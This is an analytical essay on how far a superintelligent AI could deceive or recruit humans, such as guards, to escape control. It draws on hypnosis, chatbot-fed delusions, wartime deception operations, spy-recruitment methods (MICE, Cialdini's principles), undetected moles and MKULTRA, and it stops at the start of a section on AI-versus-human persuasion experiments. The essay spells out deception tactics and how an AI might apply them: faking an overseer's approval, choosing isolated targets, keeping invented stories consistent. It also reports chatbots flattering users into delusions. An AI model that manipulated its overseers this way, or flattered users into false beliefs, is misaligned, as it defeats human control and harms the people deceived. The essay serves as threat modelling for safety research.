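Hypnosis is the nearest thing to a cognitive exploit in ordinary life. Hypnotists generally accept that it works only on willing, suggestible people and cannot make them do just anything. Some psychologists doubt that it is a special state and think people are largely going along with what the hypnotist expects.

A 1965 experiment by Martin Orne and Frederick Evans only seems to contradict this. They asked six hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of strong acid with their fingers and throw acid at an assistant, having secretly made sure that nobody could get hurt. Five of the six did everything they were told, but so did all six people in another group who had been asked to pretend to be hypnotised.

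The participants explained afterwards that they had assumed a university experiment would be safe. Trust in the situation was therefore enough to make people do something that looked extremely dangerous, and hypnosis had no detectable additional effect. This suggests that an AI would do better to use ordinary deception than to search for hypnotic words. It could convince someone that a harmful act is harmless, or that a responsible person has approved it.

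### Delusions in long chatbot conversations

Many reports since 2025 describe people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots, and some writers see these cases as early signs of superhuman persuasion. In one case, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He asked it many times whether this was real, and it reassured him. He began to recover when he put the idea to another company's chatbot, which told him it was almost certainly wrong.

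Other cases involve familiar risk factors. Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking prescribed stimulants and had slept very little.

Nobody knows exactly how common this is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users at the time, that would be about 560,000 people. But around one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so many of these users were probably ill already. The estimate doesn't measure how many became ill because of the chatbot.

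Other estimates measure different things. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander used a 2025 survey of his blog's readers to guess that between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000 develops the problem each year, depending on how strictly one defines it. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions, though they could count only cases that staff had written down. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed about 1.5 million conversations and reported in January 2026 that roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This figure describes what happened in the conversations, and most of those users presumably did not become delusional.

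Mercier's account helps explain how this can happen to people who are normally careful. Plausibility checking compares a message with what the listener already believes, so a chatbot that repeats someone's own idea in slightly stronger terms will pass the check every time. After a few hundred such steps, the person may believe something they would have laughed at on the first day. Friends would usually object along the way, but someone who spends most of the day talking to a chatbot may not hear from them. The studies of agreeable models suggest that average people are open to a mild form of this, becoming more certain of what they already thought.

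None of this required much intelligence, and as far as anyone knows the chatbots were not trying to produce delusions. An AI that was trying might produce them more often. But these chatbots amplified whatever their users brought to the conversation, which is much easier than leading someone to a belief or action chosen in advance. Influencing a particular guard this way would be harder still, because he would have to be one of the few vulnerable people and talk to the AI for weeks, mostly alone.

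## Wartime deception as a benchmark

A guard or a chatbot user usually has to judge a message alone, whereas a general staff at war employs hundreds of people to judge messages and expects the enemy to lie. These people photograph ports, question prisoners, intercept radio signals and compare the results with their spies' reports. Governments have still managed to deceive such staffs. No con artist has faced opponents as capable, so the best of these deceptions set a more demanding standard for an AI than any individual persuader does.

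Some wartime deceptions are unusually well documented. Historians can often establish what the target came to believe, what it did as a result and how the deceivers knew this, partly because the Allies captured German files in 1945.

### A resistance movement run by the secret police

In 1921 the Soviet secret police arrested Alexander Yakushev, an official who had told a friend abroad that monarchists were organising inside Russia. They persuaded him to work for them and built a fake underground movement around him, which became known as the Trust. Some of its members were real monarchists who did not know the police ran it. Its representatives met the leaders of the Russian exiles in Europe and told them that the movement was growing inside the army and the government and would take power when the time was right. They also said that terrorism or a foreign invasion would spoil its chances.

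Many exiles believed this and held back. Several foreign intelligence services, including those of Poland, Estonia and Finland, came to rely on the Trust for information about the Red Army. Visitors entered Russia by secret routes that the police controlled. One of them was Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, who crossed from Finland in 1925 to meet the movement's leaders. The police arrested and later shot him, and staged a gunfight at the border so that his friends would think he had run into a patrol. The police easily learned what their targets believed, because the targets wrote to the Trust, sent it questions and met its representatives.

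Answering those questions was also risky. In 1926 Marshal Piłsudski, the Polish leader, had his staff ask the Trust for the Soviet mobilisation plan, and he decided that the document it sent was a forgery. The following year Eduard Opperput, one of the Trust's organisers, fled to Finland and exposed the operation, which had lasted about six years. It is hard to say how much the Trust achieved, because the exiles were weak anyway and the Soviet Union, which later celebrated the operation in a television series, had a reason to exaggerate its success.

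### Spies who all worked for the other side

Britain ran a similar deception against Germany in the Second World War. Under the Double-Cross System, the Security Service, MI5, took German agents who had been caught on arrival or had given themselves up, and made many of them keep reporting to Germany under British control. Wulf Schmidt, for example, parachuted into Cambridgeshire in September 1940. A captured agent had already told the British he was coming, and he alerted the Home Guard when he had trouble with British money in a village. Under the codename TATE, he radioed Germany until the last days of the war, and the Germans awarded him the Iron Cross.

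MI5 first used the system to catch other spies and to learn what Germany wanted to know, and only later saw how useful it could be for deception. To keep its agents credible, it had to let them send much true information, most of it harmless or too late to matter. From the end of 1940 British codebreakers could read messages between German intelligence stations, so MI5 could see whether German officers trusted its agents' reports. By 1942 it believed it controlled every German agent in Britain, and it seems to have been right. The Germans thought they had a working spy network, so they paid for it and had less reason to build another.

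The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed GARBO. The British at first turned him away, so he offered his services to the Germans and sent them invented reports from Lisbon while pretending to be in Britain. He had never been to Britain, and once wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. The Germans did not notice the mistake. MI5 brought him to London in 1942, where he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, eventually created 27 imaginary sub-agents.

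### The body off Huelva

In the spring of 1943 the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily, the obvious next step from North Africa. For Operation Mincemeat, British officers dressed the body of a homeless man, Glyndwr Michael, as a major in the Royal Marines and chained a briefcase to him. A submarine left him in the sea near Huelva in Spain, where German agents had good contacts. One letter in the briefcase implied that the Allies would attack Greece and somewhere in the western Mediterranean, and would pretend to be aiming at Sicily. This gave the Germans a reason to dismiss any genuine sign of an attack on Sicily as part of the pretence.

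Spanish officials removed the letters without breaking the seals, let the Germans copy them and then returned them to the British. The British tested the paper and found that the letters had been opened. In mid-May, an intercepted German message confirmed that the high command believed the story. Germany then sent an armoured division from France to Greece.

In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) counts seven German divisions in the Balkans in early May and thirteen by 10 July, when the Allies landed in Sicily. The six additional divisions cannot all be attributed to Mincemeat, because Hitler was already worried about the Balkans and the British were running other deceptions that pointed there.

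### An army that did not exist

The Allies could not hide the nearly two million troops and several thousand ships gathering in southern England by 1944, so Operation Fortitude South misled the Germans about where the troops would land. The Allies knew from intercepted messages that Hitler and almost all his senior advisers already thought Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, was the most likely place. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the army officers Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas describe how the Allies invented an army group in south-east England and put it under General George Patton, whom the Germans expected to lead the main attack. Workers built fake headquarters and signal stations, and radio operators gradually increased the traffic of units that did not exist. Double agents supplied just enough detail for German analysts to piece the imaginary army together themselves.

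Five days before the landing, Allied codebreakers read a report from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin about a talk with Hitler. Hitler had greatly overestimated the Allied force in Britain, putting it at about eighty divisions. He expected the Allies to land in Normandy or Brittany first and then open the real front across the Strait of Dover. The deception planners therefore knew that a landing in Normandy would not by itself expose the deception.

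In the early hours of 6 June, GARBO tried to warn the Germans that the invasion fleet had sailed. The Allied command had approved the warning because it would arrive too late to be useful. The German radio operator did not answer for hours, which made GARBO look even better and let him complain bitterly about the Germans' negligence. Just after midnight on 9 June, he sent a message that took about two hours to transmit. In it he listed the forces still in England and concluded that Normandy was a diversion to draw off German reserves before a decisive attack elsewhere, probably near Calais. The message reached Hitler's headquarters that day. On 10 June the high command stopped an armoured division that had orders to leave for Normandy. The Germans had other reports with much the same content, so historians still argue about how much GARBO's mattered.

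Germany sent some armoured divisions to Normandy in the first days, but according to Whaley, 19 divisions stayed near Calais until 66 days after the landing. He estimates that the whole deception took about 2,000 people, many of them working part-time.

### How often it works

Whaley tried to find every case of strategic surprise or deception in sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. In the 67 cases of his main count, 56 attackers used deception, and 49 of those achieved surprise, or 88%. He also compared casualties across a larger set that included smaller battles and some with neither surprise nor deception. After he had removed the most extreme tenth, the averages were:

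| What the attacker managed | Battles | Enemy casualties for each of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise, without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception, but no surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

Victims who were themselves skilled deceivers did little better than anyone else. After Hitler gave up his plan to invade Britain in 1940, a deception that Whaley calls flimsy kept about 25 British divisions waiting at home for some 18 months. British officers also ran agents in the occupied Netherlands by radio for well over a year without realising the Germans had captured them. One captured agent deliberately left out the security check meant to show he was free, but London ignored the omission.

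Whaley also found that old tricks kept working, contrary to a Yugoslav officer's argument that deceivers must always find new ideas because the enemy will recognise the old ones. He described Mincemeat as a small variation on a ruse that the British had used in Palestine in 1917, when an officer dropped a bag of false papers for the Turks to find. In ten of Whaley's cases, one side obtained detailed documents about the other's plans. The recipients believed all five sets that were planted and dismissed four of the five that were genuine, so they were wrong in nine of the ten cases.

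This suggests that an AI could deceive well-defended organisations without any new method. A success rate of almost nine in ten leaves little room for improvement. Any large gain would have to come from deceiving targets that humans rarely try to deceive, or from using far fewer resources.

The 88% figure is probably too high. Whaley took his cases from histories, and historians can easily miss a deception that failed because the other side never noticed it. If they overlooked 30 such failures, the real rate would be 57%. He also looked closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, so he was more likely to find it in successful attacks than in unsuccessful ones. He admits that his figures cannot show that deception caused the surprise, since the generals who used it might have been better generals.

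### Rules of the trade

In 1980 a CIA study, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, compiled ten rules from military history, psychology and game theory. The best known is Magruder's principle, that it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already has than to change it. Operations Fortitude and Mincemeat strengthened existing German expectations of Allied landings at Calais and in the Balkans, respectively. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists the same idea among NATO's current principles.

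Several of the other rules concern timing and presentation:

- Change things gradually. In 1942 the Germans increased their jamming of British radar a little at a time, and British operators were slow to recognise it as jamming. This helped three German warships escape through the Channel.
- Save a trusted source for when the stakes are high. GARBO spent years building his reputation before he told his most important lie.
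- Do not make the evidence too easy to get. The Germans had to work to obtain the Mincemeat letters from the Spanish, which probably made them more convincing.
- Watch for side effects, including on one's own side.

The study also favors making the target sure of the wrong thing over confusing it. Whaley similarly writes that the enemy should end up "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong." Confusion is easier to produce, but a confused commander may keep troops everywhere, including the place where the attack is coming. Adding more false threats also has diminishing returns. An enemy guessing at random among three possible targets will be wrong two-thirds of the time. With nine targets, the enemy will be wrong eight-ninths of the time, but making all nine look plausible takes at least three times as much planning and equipment.

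### Channels outside the deceiver's control

Another of the maxims, often called Jones's dilemma, is named after R. V. Jones, who worked on scientific intelligence in wartime Britain. Deception gets harder as the target gains more sources of information, but a deceiver is more convincing when controlling several of those sources rather than one. The number of sources outside the deceiver's control matters most. If each of these has a 20% chance of revealing the truth, a deception has about a 33% chance of surviving five of them and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

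The calculation assumes that the target will believe the truth when it arrives, which may not happen. In 1944 many German V-1 flying bombs were falling short of central London, and British double agents whom the Germans trusted sent misleading reports about where they landed so that the Germans would not correct their aim. Some of the bombs carried radio transmitters, which let the Germans plot accurately where they fell. Jones later wrote that the Germans had believed the agents instead and concluded that something was wrong with the radio method. The deception also meant that bombs kept falling on the suburbs of south London.

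Askew and Salinas disagree, at least in part, with the view that satellites, drones and other modern sensors make military deception much harder. They think that a commander who can no longer hide troops can still influence how the enemy interprets them, by showing things that are accurate but misleading. They cite Cannae in 216 BC, where the Romans could see virtually all of Hannibal's army but mistook the weak centre of his line, which was a trap, for an opportunity. Their point holds well for intentions, which satellites cannot photograph, but less well for physical facts. An imaginary army in Kent would be far harder to maintain today, when anyone can buy satellite pictures.

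Armies also use old methods of deception in new forms. Ryan and Singer report that in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines near the village of Lyptsi. The loudspeakers played recordings of soldiers' voices, and robots then attacked somewhere else.

### Failures and deceptions nobody has discovered

A target can believe a deception and still not do what the deceiver wanted. Early in 1941 the British were preparing to attack the Italians in Eritrea from the north, and tried to convince them that the attack would come in British Somaliland, to the south-east. The Italians believed it, but instead of reinforcing Somaliland they abandoned it and sent some of the troops to Eritrea. Dudley Clarke, who had planned the deception, concluded that a deceiver should decide what the enemy is to do before deciding what the enemy should think. American doctrine now includes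 this rule, which Ryan and Singer summarise as requiring the target to make a specific decision.

In other failures the target ignores the deception. In 1943 the Allies spent months suggesting that they would cross the Channel that year, in a set of deceptions called Cockade. In September a fleet sailed towards the French coast and turned back, but the Germans, who had been moving troops out of France all summer, hardly reacted. Whaley nevertheless counts Cockade as a great success and credits it with holding in place perhaps 30 of the nearly 50 German divisions in France and the Low Countries that year. He makes a similar claim for the threat of an invasion of Norway, which Hitler had feared long before anyone encouraged that fear. But a target that does what the deceiver wanted may have intended to do it anyway, and the CIA study disagrees with Whaley about both operations.

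Deception can also fail because the target has a better source of information. In 1942, Japan planned a diversion in the Aleutian Islands to accompany its attack on Midway, but the Americans had broken enough of its naval code to know the real target and were waiting there.

The record leaves out failures that nobody wrote down, which makes human deceivers look better than they were. It also leaves out successes that nobody has discovered. Whaley finished his book before Britain revealed the Double-Cross System in 1972 and its wartime codebreaking in 1974, so he could describe Fortitude in some detail but could not explain how the British had known it was working. If Britain had kept those files closed, historians might still be underestimating Fortitude. A deception that neither side ever exposed would be missing from the record entirely, so an AI that matched Fortitude, the best deception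 on record, might still fall short of the best that humans have done.

### What a superior intellect could improve

An AI would find it much easier than humans did to keep a large story consistent. GARBO's 27 imaginary agents made 351 pairs who could have contradicted each other, and each agent's reports also had to fit the weather, the railways and whatever GARBO had written two years before. Real events kept forcing the deceivers to revise the story. When Patton had to go to France to lead a real army, they explained that he had lost his command as a punishment and announced General Lesley McNair as his successor. American bombs then killed McNair by accident in Normandy, and they had to find another general. An AI could keep track of thousands of invented people and revise all their stories within minutes.

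A superintelligent AI would probably also be better at predicting what the target will do. The plan for Somaliland failed because nobody had considered how a weak garrison would respond to news that a strong enemy was coming. A system that worked through the Italians' options might well have identified the danger. Magruder's principle still limits how much this can achieve, because a better model of a target sometimes shows only that the target believes nothing the deceiver can use. The Fortitude planners were fortunate that Hitler already believed something useful.

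An AI might need fewer accomplices too. Just before D-Day the Germans kidnapped Johnny Jebsen, one of their own intelligence officers, who was secretly helping the British and knew enough to put the double agents at risk. He apparently never talked, and the success of Fortitude may have depended on his silence. Copies of an AI could do the work of most of the clerks, analysts and agents who had to keep the secret, but not physical work such as moving dummy landing craft.

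Feedback on whether a deception is working depends partly on intelligence and partly on access. Breaking German codes was an intellectual achievement, and a more capable mind would presumably be better at it. But Britain also needed radio stations to pick up the messages, and it needed the German army to send its secrets by radio. An AI that could break into its target's computers might read the target's private discussions, but one that sees only a guard's typed replies has no comparable source of feedback, however intelligent it is.

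### What it could not improve by thinking

Britain controlled Germany's other sources of information mostly through its power as a state. Britain is an island, and in wartime its government censored the post, closed parts of the coast to visitors and, before D-Day, stopped most foreign diplomats from sending coded messages. Its fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft away. Germany had to rely on its spies because it had few other ways to learn what was happening in Britain. An AI talking to a guard could not stop him from telephoning a colleague, and greater intelligence would not change that. It could choose targets who are already isolated. It could also break into the phone system if it had the access and skill, but that would be a success at hacking rather than persuasion.

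The Allies also supported their deception with real evidence. Patton was a real general, GARBO's reports included real secrets, and Allied aircraft dropped more bombs around Calais than on Normandy to avoid revealing the landing site. Without an army or secrets, an AI would have much less to support its story, although it could build trust by doing useful work or giving good advice.

The target also needs time to respond to a deception. Ryan and Singer explain that American doctrine tells planners to allow for how long the enemy takes to collect information, analyse it, reach a decision and act on it. GARBO's message had to pass through several offices before anyone could stop a division, and an AI could not have sped up that process. Meanwhile, evidence was accumulating that Normandy was the real invasion. Every week without an attack at Calais made the story harder to believe, and no message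 could have sustained it indefinitely.

Future targets of deception will also have AI. Their systems could compare thousands of reports, and might have detected that every German spy in Britain was suspiciously successful. Askew and Salinas expect deceivers to respond by overwhelming such systems with false signals or showing them situations unlike anything in their training. A superintelligence could still fail to deceive a somewhat weaker AI that has many independent sources, much as the Trust failed to deceive Piłsudski once he had asked it for something he could check.

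## Recruiting agents, living under cover and the failed search for mind control

Wartime deceivers mostly wanted an enemy commander to put troops in the wrong place. In peacetime, intelligence services more often want one person to hand over secrets for years, at the risk of prison or death. Case officers recruit such people by finding someone useful, winning that person's trust and then asking for something dangerous. An AI that needed help from an insider would have to do something similar.

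### The recruitment cycle

Burkett (2013), in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, describes the steps that CIA officers follow. An officer first *spots* people who might have information that analysts or policymakers need, then *assesses* whether they have access to it and what might motivate them. Next the officer *develops* a relationship, *recruits* the person as an agent, trains them, and *handles* them by setting tasks and collecting the results. Eventually the officer passes the agent to a colleague or ends the relationship.

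Suppose an intelligence officer wants to know about a country's missiles and meets one of its engineers at a conference. She learns that his son hopes to study in America and finds him some information about scholarships. Over several dinners they agree that their governments would get on better if people talked informally. She then asks for something trivial, such as his ministry's internal telephone directory. Once he has handed it over, a technical report seems like a small step, and refusing would mean admitting that the directory was a mistake. She openly asks him to spy only after he has begun giving her documents.

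Most people drop out along the way. If one person in five got through each stage (assessment, development and the final pitch), the officer would have to spot 125 people to gain one agent. Volunteers, known as walk-ins, save her this work, but a slow recruitment can produce a more loyal agent. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, a former intelligence officer recalls an agent who was secretly religious in a country that banned religion. They prayed together, which became an important part of their relationship.

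### Why people agree to spy

Case officers traditionally summarise the motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. The CIA's wartime predecessor told recruiters not to try to buy people, but money became more important during the Cold War. Burkett cites a study of Americans caught spying in which 47% of the earlier spies and 74% of those from the 1980s said they did it for money. Ideology can be a stronger motive than money. Kim Philby, once a candidate to lead Britain's foreign intelligence service, spied for the Soviet Union for decades without pay.

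Compromise means blackmail or other pressure, and CIA training discourages it because agents recruited this way are angry and do as little as they can. Ego includes the wish for revenge, though Payne and Mienie (2023) list grievance as a separate motive. One of their examples is Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for America and Britain partly because he felt he had deserved a promotion.

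Burkett thinks MICE leads officers to treat agents as flawed people who need controlling, and that it does not explain why someone would keep spying for decades. He prefers RASCLS, six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini.

| Principle | How a case officer can use it |
|---|---|
| Reciprocation | Bring food and drink to every meeting, and do small favours early |
| Authority | Look successful, and hint that a powerful government stands behind the offer |
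| Scarcity | Present the offer as a chance that will soon disappear |
| Commitment and consistency | Get a small agreement first, then ask for more of the same |
| Liking | Find shared interests, and become the one person who understands the agent |
| Social proof | Describe how other agents got their documents out safely |

A concession can work as well as a gift. A Boy Scout once offered Cialdini a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, offered him a one-dollar chocolate bar instead. Cialdini bought two bars, although he says he does not like chocolate.

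Burkett supports these principles with individual cases and Cialdini's experiments but gives no success rates for officers who used them, so it is unclear how much they improve recruitment. An experienced salesperson would recognise all six principles, so even a very skilled AI recruiter might rely entirely on known methods.

Both frameworks also depend on what the target already wants. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered information for $50,000. He meant to do this only once. Victor Cherkashin, a KGB officer there, says in his memoir that he told Ames the KGB's only concern was his safety, then asked how it could protect him if it didn't know who might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA agent in the Soviet Union. If Cherkashin remembers it accurately, this was brilliant persuasion,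 but Ames had decided to commit treason before they met.

The CIA now looks for such people publicly. RUSI's *Poking the Bear* describes the agency's videos appealing to Russians already disillusioned with their government. A video can reach millions of people, and the CIA needs only a few of them to respond. An AI that needed help from one of three particular guards would have to work with whatever grievances those three had, or spend months trying to create one, because it could not search through 125 people for someone discontented.

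### Spies whom nobody noticed for years

Once an agent agrees, they have to deceive their colleagues every day, and these colleagues may be professional spy-catchers. Four cases show how long this can last:

| Spy | Organisation deceived | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | 1985–1994 | Investigators linked his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | 1979–2001, with gaps | A former Russian intelligence officer sold the FBI a file about him |
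| Ana Montes | US Defense Intelligence Agency | 1985–2001 | Investigators matched clues about an unknown Cuban agent to her travel records |
| Dozens of Cubans | CIA | Early 1960s–1987 | A Cuban intelligence officer defected and exposed them |

Ames was careless. He earned less than $70,000 a year, but paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove a $40,000 Jaguar to work. After the Soviets arrested many of the CIA's agents, it began looking for a traitor in 1986, and Ames passed two lie detector tests before his arrest.

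Hanssen was much more careful and never told the Russians his name. At one point the FBI asked him to study who might be betraying its Soviet sources, when he was betraying them himself. Investigators later spent years suspecting an innocent CIA officer. They expected the Russian file to prove that man's guilt, but it contained a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints.

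Montes spied for Cuba from the start of her career at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she was a Cuba analyst. The agency repeatedly promoted her and gave her awards for her analysis. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, but she satisfied the investigator who interviewed her. He identified her four years later, when he learned that the FBI was looking for someone who had made a particular trip to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

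The CIA believed it was recruiting Cubans to spy on their government, but nearly all of them were double agents who told the CIA what the Cuban government wanted it to hear. Some had passed lie detector tests. After the defector Florentino Aspillaga revealed this in 1987, Cuban television showed secretly filmed footage of CIA officers leaving packages for the double agents.

Records exposed Ames and Montes, and people from the side they spied for exposed Hanssen and the Cubans. None of them were caught because they looked nervous or told an implausible story. An AI acting alone would have no colleague who could defect, but it would probably leave records.

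The length of these careers is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If a service has a 10% chance of catching each spy in any given year, about 19 out of 100 equally skilled spies will last at least 16 years, as Montes did. The spies also had advantages that an AI may lack. Montes, for example, did not have to persuade anyone to give her secret documents, because reading them was her job.

### MKULTRA

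By the early 1950s the CIA was also looking for methods that did not depend on an agent's wishes. It feared that China and the Soviet Union could already control minds, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Its best-known mind-control programme, MKULTRA, ran from 1953 to 1964 under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb. In *Testimony of Stephen Kinzer*, Kinzer (2026) calls it one of the most secret government programmes in American history.

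Most of what outsiders know about MKULTRA comes from seven boxes of financial papers that the CIA overlooked when it destroyed the other files in 1973. At a public hearing recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the CIA's director counted 149 subprojects, 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions. At least 56 subprojects concerned the effects of drugs or alcohol, and eight concerned hypnosis. Others covered electroshock, extrasensory perception and magicians' tricks, which could help an officer slip a drug into a drink.

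Some experimenters drugged people without their consent. According to the National Security Archive, George Hunter White, a federal narcotics agent, posed as a bohemian artist and lured strangers to an apartment, where he drugged them and recorded their behaviour. Some people became ill for hours or days after such tests, and at least one went to hospital, according to a CIA account. Other researchers offered addicts heroin to take part in LSD experiments. In 1953 the CIA secretly gave LSD to Frank Olson, a scientist at an army laboratory, and about a week later he fell to his death from a hotel window. Nobody knows how many people the programme harmed or killed.

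Official inquiries in the 1970s dealt mainly with these abuses, but CIA representatives also told Congress in 1977 that the search for mind control had been, in O'Neill's words, a colossal failure (*Statement for the Record*, 2026). Gottlieb had concluded by the early 1960s that there was no such thing as mind control. The National Security Archive's *LSD, Assassination Plots, Domestic Spying Highlights of Sidney Gottlieb Depositions* (2025) includes the judgement that LSD tests and operations were "probably not a high pay-off program".

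John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist, told the senators that by about 1962 he was satisfied that nobody had a secret drug or device for brainwashing. He said interrogators got their results by isolating prisoners and questioning them under stress for a long time. He complained that the film *The Manchurian Candidate*, about a brainwashed assassin, had "made something impossible look plausible". His testimony appears in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy's *Testimony of Philip Goldman, Former Employee, Central Intelligence Agency*.

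Gittinger thought that isolation and stress could produce any change an interrogator wanted, which is hard to believe when so few American prisoners in Korea defected. Burkett's explanation for the false confessions of captured American airmen is that their Chinese interrogators first got them to admit that life in America was not perfect, then had them write this down, expand on it and defend it. Some came to believe, for a time, that they had committed war crimes. Both explanations involve old methods, and they are compatible, since an isolated prisoner has nobody to tell him that his latest statement is absurd.

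### What the failure rules out

The journalist Tom O'Neill disputes that MKULTRA failed. He told a House hearing in June 2026 about a 1956 report by Louis Jolyon West, a psychiatrist working for the programme. West claimed to have used hypnotic suggestion to replace someone's memory of a real event with a false one. The version the CIA gave Congress left this claim out, according to the transcript in Rev's *MKUltra Congressional Hearing*.

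If O'Neill is right about the two versions, somebody misled Congress. But West was reporting to the agency that paid him, so his word alone is weak evidence that the method worked. Even if it did, planting a false memory is far from controlling what someone does. It is also less extraordinary than it sounds, because psychologists in the 1990s used ordinary suggestion to lead some volunteers to falsely remember getting lost in a shopping centre as children.

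More evidence may appear. *CIA declassifying newly discovered MKUltra documents* (Cathell, 2026) reported that the agency was preparing to release more files, though the task force's chairwoman said these files concerned forgery. Truthdig's *Millennial MAGA Meets MKULTRA* accused her task force of preferring conspiracy theories to the documented history.

The CIA admitted that MKULTRA's tests on unsuspecting people made little scientific sense, because the observers had no scientific training and could seldom follow anyone for more than a few hours. They would not have noticed a drug that made people 5% more agreeable, but even a narcotics agent watching through a two-way mirror would have noticed one that made people obey orders. MKULTRA is therefore fairly good evidence that LSD, hypnosis and the other techniques it tried do not give anyone reliable control over a person, though the tests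 could easily have missed weaker effects.

MKULTRA's failure is also weak evidence about methods the CIA could not have tried. Its researchers could not watch a living brain at work in any detail, or test a million messages on a model of the listener. Kinzer told the hearing that Gottlieb may have been right only about his own time, because neuroscience and AI have advanced since then. That is possible, but he gave no evidence that anyone has found such a method. An AI talking through a screen also could not drug people or lock them up, as MKULTRA did. Since those powers did not produce control, words alone seem less likely to, though an AI would choose its words far better than Gottlieb's staff did.

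### Hidden competence and hidden failure

MKULTRA and the Cuban double agents make the CIA look incompetent. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, an online essay for effective altruists (people who try to do good as effectively as possible), argues that such impressions are biased. Badly run offices have high staff turnover, so they supply many of the former employees who talk to outsiders. Well-managed offices with important secrets lose fewer people and reveal less. An agency may also benefit from looking harmless.

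According to the essay, employees of intelligence agencies almost never accept bribes from foreigners, because they assume that anyone offering money is testing their loyalty. This fits Ames and Hanssen, who approached the Soviets themselves and so knew that the buyer was real. It also suggests that even a persuasive offer from a stranger can fail because the target has learned to distrust all such offers, and an AI would face the same suspicion.

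One reader of the essay replied that Western agencies are neither very efficient nor very interested in the long term. Another objected to its claim that accurate lie detectors may be close, pointing out that the research cited did not support it.

The essay is probably right that agencies contain both excellent and terrible offices, but secrecy hides failures too. The CIA burned most of its MKULTRA files, and would probably not have publicised the Cuban affair if Cuban television had not done so. The known failures also put some limit on what the agency could have been hiding. If it had possessed a reliable truth drug or a way of controlling agents, it could have used either on its Cuban recruits long before 1987. The best human spies may be considerably better than the record shows, but their success probably came from patience and careful organisation rather than a secret method of mind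 control.

### AI as a case officer's assistant

Mulligan, who served as a CIA case officer before joining RAND, expects AI to make human officers more persuasive. Before a meeting, an officer could give a language model an agent's social media posts and reports of earlier meetings. The model would suggest what to say, which topics to avoid, how to answer likely objections and what to wear. Officers could also get advice through an earpiece during the conversation. He thinks some AI researchers would respond to the pitch that only the United States can make sure AI develops safely.

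AI would also help fabricators, people who sell invented intelligence. Few have had the imagination and memory to do it for long. A language model could keep the story consistent and catch factual errors like Juan Pujol's mistake about wine in Glasgow. It could also produce supporting photographs and documents, which used to require an intelligence service.

Mulligan hopes that AI will help officers check their sources too. He suggests letting an AI handle first contact with walk-ins, most of whom are fabricators, mentally disturbed or sent by the other side. He also cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse elsewhere. Even 98% accuracy would not be enough to find a traitor, because in an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, it would flag about 200 loyal people along with about ten spies.

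He nevertheless expects old-fashioned espionage to become more valuable. If a government hid each of its important phone calls among ten fake ones, eavesdroppers might not be able to tell which was real, but a human agent inside the government could. Officers may also have to rely more on hidden packages and brief meetings if AI makes electronic messages insecure. Cameras and pattern recognition will make meetings harder to hide, but a security service can't check every paper cup dropped in a city for a memory card. Mulligan adds that if people ever lost control of an AI, these methods would let them communicate without it listening.

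*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, gives AI a larger role. It describes systems that search for discontented officials, build psychological profiles of them and hold hundreds of long conversations at once under false identities. A human officer would take over when a target became interested and would make the final decision to recruit. Such systems could greatly reduce the cost of the early stages, where most candidates drop out, but would help much less when only a handful of people have the necessary access.

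SCSP is inconsistent about whether an AI could do the rest of the job. It expects AI personas to build rapport and trust with targets, but also claims that no algorithm can build the trust needed to make someone betray their country. It offers little support for the second claim beyond a remark by the head of MI6 that the bond between an officer and an agent is "uniquely stubbornly human". People already confide in chatbots, so trust does not seem to be the obstacle. An agent also needs to believe that somebody will pay them, protect their family and get them out of the country if things go wrong. An AI could offer this convincingly if it worked for an intelligence service or successfully pretended to.

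## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Researchers can compare AI and human persuaders by randomly assigning volunteers to talk to one or the other and measuring how far each changes people's minds, though they can't fairly test spy recruitment this way. In the largest such experiment, which ran from 2025 to 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced, including champion debaters. The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more in the same time, so the result does not settle whether undiscovered methods of persuasion exist.

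In most of these experiments, participants rate a statement such as "The UK should keep the monarchy" from 0 to 100, hold a typed conversation with a persuader, and rate the statement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats or smartphones. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

### From rough parity to a clear lead

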